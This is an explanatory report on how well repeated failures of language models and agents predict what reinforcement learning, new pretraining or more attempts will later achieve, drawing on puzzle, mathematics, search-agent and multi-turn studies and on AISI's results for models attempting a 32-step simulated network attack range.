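If the starting model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times. Its average success rate was then below 0.023%, or about one in 4,300, at 95% confidence. The failures alone do not show whether its attempts were nonsense or one small correction away from a solution.

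Partial credit separated failures that count the same under pass@128. If one program passes 60% of the tests and another passes 40%, the first gets a positive advantage and the second a negative one, although both would score zero under pass/fail. The warm-up could work only because some failed programs passed more tests than others. An evaluator who had kept the test results from the original 128 attempts would already have had this information.

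The raw share of tests passed can mislead, however. A program that rejects every tape passes all the tests in which rejection is the right answer. Even a rising share does not guarantee eventual success. Sun and colleagues tried the same warm-up on a harder family called PREPEND, in which the program has to put a given run of colours at the front of the tape. Painters can only add to the end, so the program has to do this indirectly. For example, it can paint a marker, paint the new colours behind it, and then move the original colours from front to back, one at a time, until the marker reaches the front. The share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, as it had with HAS, but no program passed every test at any point in training.

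The same starting model occasionally solved puzzles from a related family called REGEX, in which the program has to recognize tapes that fit a repeating pattern. This was another sign that HAS might be learnable. When Sun and colleagues trained the model first on basic puzzles, then on REGEX, and finally on HAS, it mastered HAS. When they replaced REGEX with COMPR, a family of similar difficulty in which the program reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold, the model never got far with HAS. But to recognize success on REGEX as a sign, an evaluator would have needed to know that REGEX and HAS share a method, which can't be inferred from their difficulty.

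### The case that training only makes successes more frequent

Sun and colleagues were responding in part to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing successes more frequent but adds no fundamentally new ones. If that is generally true, sampling the model enough times before training should reveal everything that such training can achieve.

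Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the tests typically allowed up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt. As the number of attempts rose, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

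One of their training runs shows both changes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on those and 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
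| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became more than four times as reliable on the training problems, but the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 other problems, a larger drop than chance would normally produce.

The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model also solved. Of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model did not solve.

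Lucky guesses could explain some of the starting models' late successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To test this explanation, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves kept their shape. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems and found that the starting model had at least one sound solution to five of the six they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every unit test.

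There is therefore strong evidence that these starting models could already solve a wide range of problems given enough attempts. The evidence about problems they couldn't solve is much weaker, because there were few of them. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the starting model already solved 96.2% in 256 attempts, which left only 19 problems on which training could have shown anything new. The training also used a pass/fail reward and eight attempts per problem, so the model learned nothing from a problem if all eight attempts failed. Yue and colleagues suggest that later methods might get further with better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment.

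The Manufactoria result is compatible with all of this. Training began with no successes and used a reward that did not require any. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can sharpen existing abilities or produce new ones, depending on the reward, the data and the difficulty of the task.

Some of the dispute is about wording. Since almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero, one can always describe training as making an existing answer more frequent. That description would apply even to the HAS puzzles, where the success rate rose from less than one in 4,300 attempts to nearly every attempt. But sampling can preview a capability only if the earlier success rate is high enough to observe, and on these puzzles it wasn't.

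### When no attempt earns a reward

Repeated failures would be good evidence about what reinforcement learning could do next if the zero-reward problem always stopped training. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the problem on a simple search task. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to give the path from the centre to the end of one branch. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using four methods, three of which other researchers had designed to cope better when successes are rare. No attempt earned a reward at any point in training under any of the four methods.

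Two of the methods were supposed to give credit for individual steps. VinePPO scores a step by sampling several continuations from just before and just after it and comparing how often they succeed. If the model never succeeds from either point, both success rates are zero and the step provides no learning signal. This kind of partial credit depends on fully correct solutions, whereas the tests in Manufactoria could reward a program that was only partly right. The other method used a more capable model to generate the continuations. About half of the steps then received a nonzero score, but training still failed, and the answers often degenerated into repeated characters.

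Adding easier problems worked, with no change to the training method. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in stars with five branches of five nodes, the model learned the hard task as well. Stars with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. Branches with only two nodes did not help either, because the model could look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all the sizes worked, which helps developers who do not know in advance which easier problems are useful.

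A model trained only on the five-branch stars solved about 65% of the ten-branch stars, although the starting model had failed on the hard stars throughout training. Sun and colleagues saw a similar transfer with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate skills, such as handling a rotating box or a moving box, the model solved 60–70% of several combinations that it had almost never solved before. It remained near zero on special cases with perfectly periodic motion, which required a different kind of solution.

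Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, offer the best evidence that zero successes can predict continued failure. They wrote problems in which a familiar formula stops being valid. For example, a linear formula accurately estimates the warming effect of a small increase in carbon dioxide, but a doubling requires a logarithmic one. Their training study covered 70 such cases, with 1,280 samples per case (64 on each of 20 problems). Qwen3-8B never gave a correct answer for 14 of the cases. After pass/fail training, it still had not learned 13 of those 14, whichever version of the reward they used.

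The researchers chose eight cases that the model had not learned and trained it for another 200 steps, sampling each problem about ten times as often. The model still learned none of them, and for seven, none of roughly 8,500 attempts earned a reward. It learned all ten of the cases in which more than 10% of its original answers had been correct. Within this experiment, sampling before training predicted well which cases the model would learn. For a randomly chosen pair of one learned and one unlearned case, the number of problems solved in 64 attempts ranks them correctly about 91% of the time.

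A few worked examples were often enough to overcome these failures. Ran and colleagues took 17 cases that had resisted reinforcement learning and randomly assigned each zero, one, two or four examples, which the model studied before training resumed. Across two runs, the model learned 16 of the 26 case-and-run combinations with examples and none of the eight without. Studying a single example raised accuracy to only 3.3%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 55%. The same model had written the examples, with the correct formula in its prompt. It could use the formula but hardly ever produced it unprompted, so very little information was needed to make the problem learnable. A repeat with a second model went in the same direction but missed the threshold that Ran and colleagues had set in advance.

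Cai and colleagues got a similar result in mathematics with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then tried three rounds of training in which the model first studied a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. The share rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. Two of their three tests have only 30 problems each, so a single problem moves the score by more than three points, but the average over five models is more reliable. Because a stronger model supplied the solutions, this is not evidence that reinforcement learning finds new methods alone. It does show that a developer may need to add very little for the next version to solve problems that the current one failed 256 times.

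### How firm the zeros are

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, makes the strongest claim about a larger model. It describes training GLM 4.5 Air, an open model much bigger than the others here, to answer questions by searching documents. On biomedical reports, the best of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the starting model. Databricks takes this to mean that the trained model solves problems in two attempts that the starting model cannot solve in 16. But a report's score is the share of expected facts it contains, so the gain may come from more complete reports rather than from answering questions that the starting model could not.

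A second test in *KARL* uses questions with a single right answer. Of the questions that the starting model failed all 16 times, the trained model answered 37.2% correctly at least once in 16 attempts. Databricks had removed these questions from the training data, so the model must have improved through training on other questions.

However, 16 attempts are too few to show that a question was out of reach. If the starting model had about a 3% chance per attempt on each of those questions, it would have solved about 37% of them at least once in a second set of 16 attempts, without any training. The true rates surely varied, and some of the gain is probably real, because a third of the partly solved questions became fully solved while only 6.4% of the fully solved ones fell below that level. A fresh set of 16 attempts by the starting model would show how much of the change was luck. The result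 is also an early one for multi-turn agents, whose failures raise further problems.

The experiments differ greatly in which success rates their failures can rule out. The table gives the highest success rate per attempt that is compatible with each run of failures at 95% confidence.

| Study | Starting model | Failures in a row | Success rate could still be | What training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
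| *KARL* | GLM 4.5 Air | 16 per question | 17% | practice on other questions |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 128 per puzzle | 2.3% | partial credit |
| Cai and colleagues | five models, 7–8 billion parameters | 256 per problem | 1.2% | a few teacher solutions |
| Ran and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 1,280 per case | 0.23% | pass/fail reward only |

Pooling the puzzles in Sun and colleagues' study gives a much tighter upper limit of 0.023% on the average success rate. Theirs is therefore the best-supported finding of zero success that training later overturned. Ran and colleagues also had a well-supported finding of zero success, but training mostly did not overturn it.

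False successes also matter when an evaluator counts rare events. Ran and colleagues took the rare programs from their starting models that had given the right answer and tested them with new numbers. Only about half still gave the right answer. The rest had been right by coincidence, so an evaluator may need to check even a single success in a thousand attempts before treating it as a sign of a future capability.

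### From small models to a new generation

Most of these experiments start with a finished model of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and train it on a narrow set of tasks. They show that a model can fail a problem repeatedly and still learn to solve it with further training. They also identify some conditions under which repeated failure is a poor guide to what training can achieve: a reward for partial progress, practice on suitable easier problems, or a few worked examples. They cannot show how often a frontier model's failures will turn out the same way. Researchers choose puzzles like HAS that they expect to be informative, and a developer training on thousands of kinds of task has many more chances to include a useful easier problem.

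Developers usually change the pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, when they build a new generation of models. Even if reinforcement learning could only make a model's existing successes more frequent, new pretraining would change which problems the model can sometimes solve. A result like that of Yue and colleagues therefore applies only to what reinforcement learning can do to a given model and does not limit the model's successor.

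The physics study includes a comparison of this kind. Qwen3-8B never solved 14 of the cases in 1,280 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of almost the same size, never solved five. The newer model therefore had some success on at least nine of the older model's 14, whereas reinforcement learning had taught the older model only one of them. A 27-billion-parameter model of the newer generation also failed on five, so size alone does not explain the difference.

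On a separate set of 46 problems with the same kind of trap, Qwen3-8B scored 2.2% before training and 16.8% after it. Qwen3.5-9B scored 34.8% before Ran and colleagues trained it and 54.9% afterwards. Frontier models that could reason at length before answering scored 97–99%. The models differ in size, pretraining and reasoning time, so these scores cannot show which difference mattered most. But someone who predicted the other models' scores from Qwen3-8B's samples would have been badly wrong, even if they had correctly predicted what reinforcement learning would do to Qwen3-8B.

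## Tool-using agents: likely single steps and unlikely complete runs

In most of the training experiments so far, the model gave a single answer per attempt. An agent acts, sees the result and acts again, so its success can depend on a long series of decisions and on whether it notices its mistakes. A model that usually picks sensible actions may still almost never complete a whole run. Two studies from 2026 compared agents before and after reinforcement learning to see what the training changes.

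### Attempts and turns as separate budgets

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may last at most T turns. To estimate it, an evaluator fixes T and applies the usual pass@k estimator to the attempts made under that limit. At T = 0 the agent can't use its tools, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

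One example is a question about the nationality of a film's director, put to an agent that has to look facts up. With two searches, the agent can look up the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. With one search, it can look up the film but not the director, whose name it doesn't know at the start. Each attempt starts from nothing, so a hundred one-search attempts can find the film's page a hundred times without ever using the name on it to look up the director. The agent might remember the director from its training, or guess the nationality, which is easy in a hundred tries. If neither works, more attempts won't make up for the missing second search.

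Real benchmark questions often don't require both steps. Zhai and colleagues took theirs from *HotpotQA* (2018), a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Its "bridge" questions have the same form as the film question, and each comes with ten paragraphs to search. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions and found that only 27 needed both steps. In one of the others, the reader has to find the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader can answer without looking up the reserve.

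The agents' scores fit that finding. The table shows how many of 100 bridge questions Zhai and colleagues' agent solved at least once in 64 attempts, before and after training.

| Searches allowed per attempt | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 |

The starting model solved two thirds of the questions with one search. Allowing a second search added nine more, and was more efficient than making more attempts. Sixteen attempts with two searches per attempt solved 65% of the questions, about as many as 64 attempts with one search per attempt.

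However, allowing more turns can lower an agent's success rate. Zhai and colleagues prove that pass@(k,T) can't fall as T rises, but the proof assumes that an agent acts the same way when it has more turns available. On comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, the starting model's success rate on a single attempt fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five. The drop is too large to be chance over 6,400 attempts, so the agent must have behaved differently when it could keep searching. Evaluators therefore have to measure each depth separately.

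Without search, the starting model solved only 6% of the comparison questions in 64 attempts, even though many of the questions name both possible answers. A version trained to imitate example runs solved 67% under the same conditions. In most of its failures, the starting model probably kept trying to search and never gave an answer, but the score doesn't distinguish missing answers from wrong ones.

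### Five questions gained and one lost

Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 200 HotpotQA questions, half comparison and half bridge. They rewarded only correct final answers. They then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five searches per attempt on the HotpotQA questions. The other 100 problems were mathematics without tools, which served as a control because the training included no mathematics.

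| Category (100 problems each) | Solved before | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison: two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge: the second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do substantially on bridge questions and modestly on comparison questions, and had no effect on mathematics. But the gains and losses in the two search categories are identical. Six bridge questions moved on or off the list of solved problems, and so did six mathematics problems, even though mathematics was the control and training should have made no difference there.

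Only the direction of the changes differs. If each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time, so the bridge result alone is weak evidence. The two search categories together have ten gains and two losses, and a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that training helped on search questions generally, but not that it helped more on sequential questions.

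Other results from the study are also weak. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the model solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. A variant given a bonus for trying new searches gained four questions and lost three, though a hardware conflict had cut its training short. The trained model's net gain on bridge questions was also four when it was allowed only one search, so getting better at chaining searches may not explain the gain.

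The paper's uncertainty estimates range from two to eight bridge questions gained and from one to five lost, so the ranges overlap. They also omit some uncertainty because Zhai and colleagues resampled each question at its observed success rate. This treats a question with 64 failures and no successes as impossible, although its true success rate could be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate it from the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, which shrinks only if the evaluator adds questions. With 100 questions per category, the sample is small for detecting a difference of four points.

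On all five gained questions, the starting model's first search had turned up the right linking name, but in 64 attempts it never used that name successfully. It asked the first question again in other words, made the second search too specific, or took the wrong name from the paragraph. The trained model made almost the same first search and then copied the right name into the second. Five cases chosen after the fact can't prove much, but they show how a model can fail a question 64 times and still need only a small correction to solve it.

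Zhai and colleagues describe the training as shifting probability among strategies the starting model already had. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the starting model could not answer the new questions in any number of attempts. If the model already had the strategies, a few hundred more attempts might have produced some of the answers.

The study has better evidence that the method of training matters. Zhai and colleagues also trained the starting model to imitate expert runs on the same 200 questions. The imitating agent solved only 73 bridge questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitating agent failed, and the reverse was true of only one. Chance would produce such a split about 2% of the time. Imitation made the agent's searches much less varied. Its 64 attempts at a question contained about 15 different search sequences on average,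 compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

### Better choices after a mistake

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, ran a broader set of experiments, mainly on the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used four main benchmarks:

- FrozenLake, a grid puzzle in which the agent has to find its way to a goal;
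- DeepCoder-MT, in which it submits a program, sees the test results and revises;
- BFCL, which requires correct calls to software tools;
- InterCode-SQL, which requires database queries.

On all four, the trained models stayed ahead of their starting models at up to 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for single-answer mathematics, where the starting models caught up. The trained models' lead held for three training algorithms, for models from two other families, and for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. These results are much broader evidence than six changed questions that training can extend the range of tasks an agent can solve, although Zhu and colleagues report averages and not which tasks each model solved.

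The advantage depended heavily on depth. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts, before and after training with GRPO, the algorithm used for the Manufactoria puzzles.

| Benchmark | Full limit (turns) | Before, quarter of limit | After, quarter of limit | Before, full limit | After, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
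| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL | 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With the full number of turns, the trained model solved 4 to 13 percentage points more of the tasks than the starting model, but with a quarter as many turns it did no better on any of the four sets of tasks. Someone who had capped the turns to save money would have concluded that the training had no effect. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible within the lower limit, but that can't explain the programming and database results, because a single correct submission solves those tasks.

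If training had made every action a little better, some of the gain should have remained under the tighter limit. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested single actions. They collected situations from the middle of runs, half from each model's runs, and had both models propose 16 next actions in each. FrozenLake is simple enough that they could calculate exactly how good each move was. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each proposed program by the share of tests it passed. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT ones. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for complete runs rose by 0.331, while the average score of single actions fell by 0.097.

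The result reversed when the previous step was a mistake. The trained model then chose better actions in 65.7% of cases on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. It also finished the task more often from the same starting point (51.3% versus 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% versus 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT).

Zhu and colleagues had planted these errors themselves. On FrozenLake they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and on DeepCoder-MT they had a smaller model damage the program. They call both methods proxies, not rigorous definitions of an error. They also ran a smaller test on BFCL, using 191 unfinished runs, about half from each model, that contained a natural error in a tool call. The trained model corrected the error with its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model. The results for planted and natural errors agree, which makes the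 finding more believable.

The trained model's actions also improved relative to the starting model's as a run went on, from slightly worse early in the run to better late in it. This may partly be the same effect measured again, because an agent that is still working late in a run is more likely to have made mistakes.

Training can also improve single actions. GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps by comparing actions taken from the same situation, improved single moves on FrozenLake, where situations recur often. It didn't do so consistently on DeepCoder-MT, where they rarely recur. Zhu and colleagues also varied the turn limit during training, so the agent could not always count on having time to fix mistakes. On DeepCoder-MT, this raised Qwen3-4B's score at a quarter of the turns from 29.2% to 38.1%, and single actions improved too. How well single-step tests track an agent's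 overall ability therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

### The probability of one transcript

To look for an explanation, Zhu and colleagues examined the probabilities that the two models assign to each other's behaviour on Terminal-Bench. They first computed the negative logarithm of each action's probability under the starting model, considering only the actions. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the starting model's own, and the two distributions overlapped substantially, so the trained model's actions were mostly ones the starting model might plausibly have taken.

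For complete runs they used a cumulative log-likelihood ratio, which adds up over all turns how much more probable each response is under the trained model:

log-likelihood ratio = Σ_t [log P_trained(response_t | history_t) − log P_start(response_t | history_t)]

For the trained model's successful runs, the total was about 228. Since these are natural logarithms, a typical successful transcript was about 10^99 times more probable under the trained model than under the starting model. For the starting model's own successes, the total was about 26. Zhu and colleagues infer that the starting model can produce each step but is extremely unlikely to produce the whole sequence. That would explain how a model can take sensible actions and still fail in as many attempts as it is practical to run.

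The explanation is plausible, but these numbers do not prove it, because the probability of one transcript is not the probability of success. An agent succeeds if it produces any transcript that completes the task, and there are usually an enormous number of them:

P(success) = sum of P(transcript) over all successful transcripts

Suppose a run contains 329 places where the agent can choose between two equally good wordings. The starting model picks one at random each time, and the trained model always picks the same one. The trained model's transcript then has a log-likelihood ratio of 329 × ln 2, or about 228, even if both models succeed every time.

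Some of the measured difference probably comes from wording, because the ratio for complete runs covers all the reasoning text between actions as well as the actions themselves. Zhu and colleagues scored only the actions when they tested whether single steps were plausible. The size of the ratio also doesn't track the size of the improvement. When they compared runs of similar length, the gap between the trained and starting models' ratios was about 186 on Terminal-Bench and 806 on BFCL, but training with GRPO raised the share of BFCL tasks solved in eight attempts by only four percentage points for the smaller model and seven for the larger.

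Even the figure of 26 is too large to reflect only a higher success rate. If the agents had sampled from the same probabilities used for scoring, the average ratio over the starting model's successes on a task could not exceed the logarithm of the factor by which training raised the success rate. An improvement from 1% to 100% would allow at most 4.6. The figure is probably higher because Zhu and colleagues sampled at a low temperature and dropped unlikely tokens, but scored the transcripts with the models' unadjusted probabilities. The experiment in which both models continued from the same error is better evidence for their account, because it counted successes directly.

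### Errors and recovery in long tasks

If errors were independent, an evaluator could estimate an agent's chance of finishing a long task from its success rate on single steps, as in the earlier calculation for 100 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this estimate can be too optimistic. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy therefore averaged no more than about 95.5% per turn.

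Accuracy fell as the runs went on, partly because earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of previous turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers, and models did worse at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong answers. Larger models were just as susceptible. But versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

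In a related test, models had to do many additions in a single turn. When it had to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 could do only a few, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. A majority vote over parallel attempts helped only slightly. The task is artificial, and a single wrong total counts as failure, so it shows how errors accumulate but not how well an agent can repair them.

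Small agents could get much better at recovering from their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B on two agent benchmarks, using a stronger model to judge each step. Between 79% and 96% of runs contained at least one error, and the agent later recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps.

The effect on a long task can be very large. Suppose an agent typically makes ten errors during a task and has to correct all of them, with each correction independent of the others. The table uses the two correction rates that Zhu and colleagues measured on BFCL and adds a higher one for comparison.

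| Chance of correcting each error | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 27.2% (starting model) | 1 in 450,000 |
| 41.4% (trained model) | 1 in 6,800 |
| 90% | 35% |

All three agents would get the same score on a test of single actions taken from states with no earlier mistakes. The first two would also probably fail every one of a thousand attempts at the full task, so neither kind of test would reveal that the second agent is 66 times more likely to succeed than the first. The third agent's success would look like a sudden jump in ability. The exact numbers mean little, because real errors are not independent and an agent that gets better at avoiding a kind of mistake may also get better at fixing it. But the example illustrates how an improvement in recovery alone can produce a capability that these tests miss. An evaluator could anticipate that improvement by starting the agent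 from states that already contain a mistake and measuring how often the agent corrects it.

Recovery helps only if the agent has turns left and the mistake is reversible. An agent that sends a payment or deletes a database may be unable to undo it. On tasks like these, the agent has to get the important steps right the first time, and the standard training that Zhu and colleagues studied gave no consistent advantage there.

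## The Last Ones: a 32-step simulated network attack

Most of the agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments were small models working on fairly short tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has tested leading commercial models on a much longer task, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, making it the first model to do so.

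### The range and its two scores

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the simulated network has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The agent starts with access to the network, and the steps run from an initial survey to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

The range is in some ways easier to attack than a real company's network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so a mistake wastes little more than tokens. These conditions favor an agent that recovers well from errors, the skill that training improved most in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

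AISI reports how many runs finish the attack and the average number of steps completed. A run may use up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) explains that when the record of a run gets too long for the model to read, a summary replaces the earlier turns. The paper also reports that the agent learns whether it has finished the task but gets no signal of partial progress. The step count is therefore available only to the evaluator.

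### Complete runs and average steps

The table shows the results that AISI published between April and July 2026, some jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Reported | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | not stated | 6 of 10 |
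| GPT-5.5 | May | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version from later in the same model's development). AISI remarks that a notable jump in capability doesn't always need a new model release. The evidence from this range alone is weak, though, because if both versions had been equally good, the newer one would still have accounted for at least six of their nine complete runs about 18% of the time.

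A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, adds to the evidence. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it. That version got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so its attempts did not show what it could do at the later steps, and AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

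Reliably solving separate tasks did not guarantee a complete run either. AISI also has a set of self-contained hacking tasks, six of which it estimates would each take an expert at least eight hours. It reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, using only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The newer version still failed to finish The Last Ones in four of its ten attempts.

In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well below the most recent leading models. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and that the strongest finished six or seven attempts out of ten. GLM-5.2, also open-weight, averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3's average is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are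 Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly puts two other recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones.

### What each score would have predicted before April

The number of complete runs gave no warning. Six models older than Mythos Preview had attempted the range with the full 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each and the other four models five times each. None of the 40 attempts completed the range, so all six models had the same score of zero.

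But those zeros were weak evidence. After ten failures, Claude Opus 4.6's chance of finishing could still have been as high as 26%, not far below the 30% that Mythos Preview then achieved. If the two models had been equally capable, all three complete runs would have come from Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. Kimi K3 finished once while averaging almost the same number of steps as Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 would plausibly have finished too if AISI had run it more often.

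McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per attempt, so another hundred attempts would have been affordable at no more than about $8,000. If the true success rate was 3%, a hundred attempts would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Completing The Last Ones therefore counts as a missed capability only for an evaluator who stops at about ten attempts, because nobody has shown that Claude Opus 4.6 would have failed all hundred attempts.

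The average number of steps was more informative because it showed that Claude Opus 4.6 typically got halfway. Turning this into a forecast requires an assumption about how hard the steps are. The simplest is that every step has the same success rate q and that a run ends at the first step the agent can't complete. Then

average steps = q + q² + … + q³²

chance of a complete run = q³²

An average of 16 steps gives a q of just over 95%, so about 22% of runs should finish. Someone who made this calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 would have expected about two complete runs in ten, with about a 9% chance of seeing none. The sensible forecast was that complete runs were close and might already be possible.

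The forecast would have been somewhat too high. The same formula gives 46% for the April version of Mythos Preview, which finished 30% of its runs, and 25% for Kimi K3, which finished 10%. For the three models together, it predicts about nine complete runs in 30, but they completed four. Chance would produce such a shortfall only about 2% of the time. The most likely reason for it is that some later steps are harder than the earlier ones.

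An average also doesn't show where runs stop. Mythos Preview's ten April runs completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three complete runs. The other seven averaged just under 18 steps, only about two more than Claude Opus 4.6, so most of the rise in the average came from the complete runs. This would make sense if the range had a serious obstacle somewhere in the middle and a model that got past it could often complete the rest. In that case, a small improvement at one step would be enough to turn repeated failure into several successes. An evaluator would need success rates for each stage to tell the effect of such an obstacle apart from a general improvement.

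### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

Older models could have failed on The Last Ones because they had too few attempts or too few tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied how the token budget affects results on seven benchmarks, including this one. They gave each model a much larger budget than evaluators normally allow and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded.

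The main experiment compared three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) with three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. The results for the two cyber benchmarks came from AISI's earlier data, which covers ten models on the short hacking tasks and five on The Last Ones.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Most tokens per attempt | Usual upper budget | Points gained beyond it |
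|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 86 | 10 million | 7.3 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repair | 100 | 30 million | 16 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | research mathematics | 12 | 10 million | 1 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 100 | 5 million | 64,000 | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | medical conversations | 100 | 10 million | 16,000 | 0.3 |
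| Cyber CTFs | short hacking tasks | 71 | 50 million | | |
| The Last Ones | network attack | 1 | 100 million | | |

Each model had five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. A model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or started repeating itself, and the attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct.

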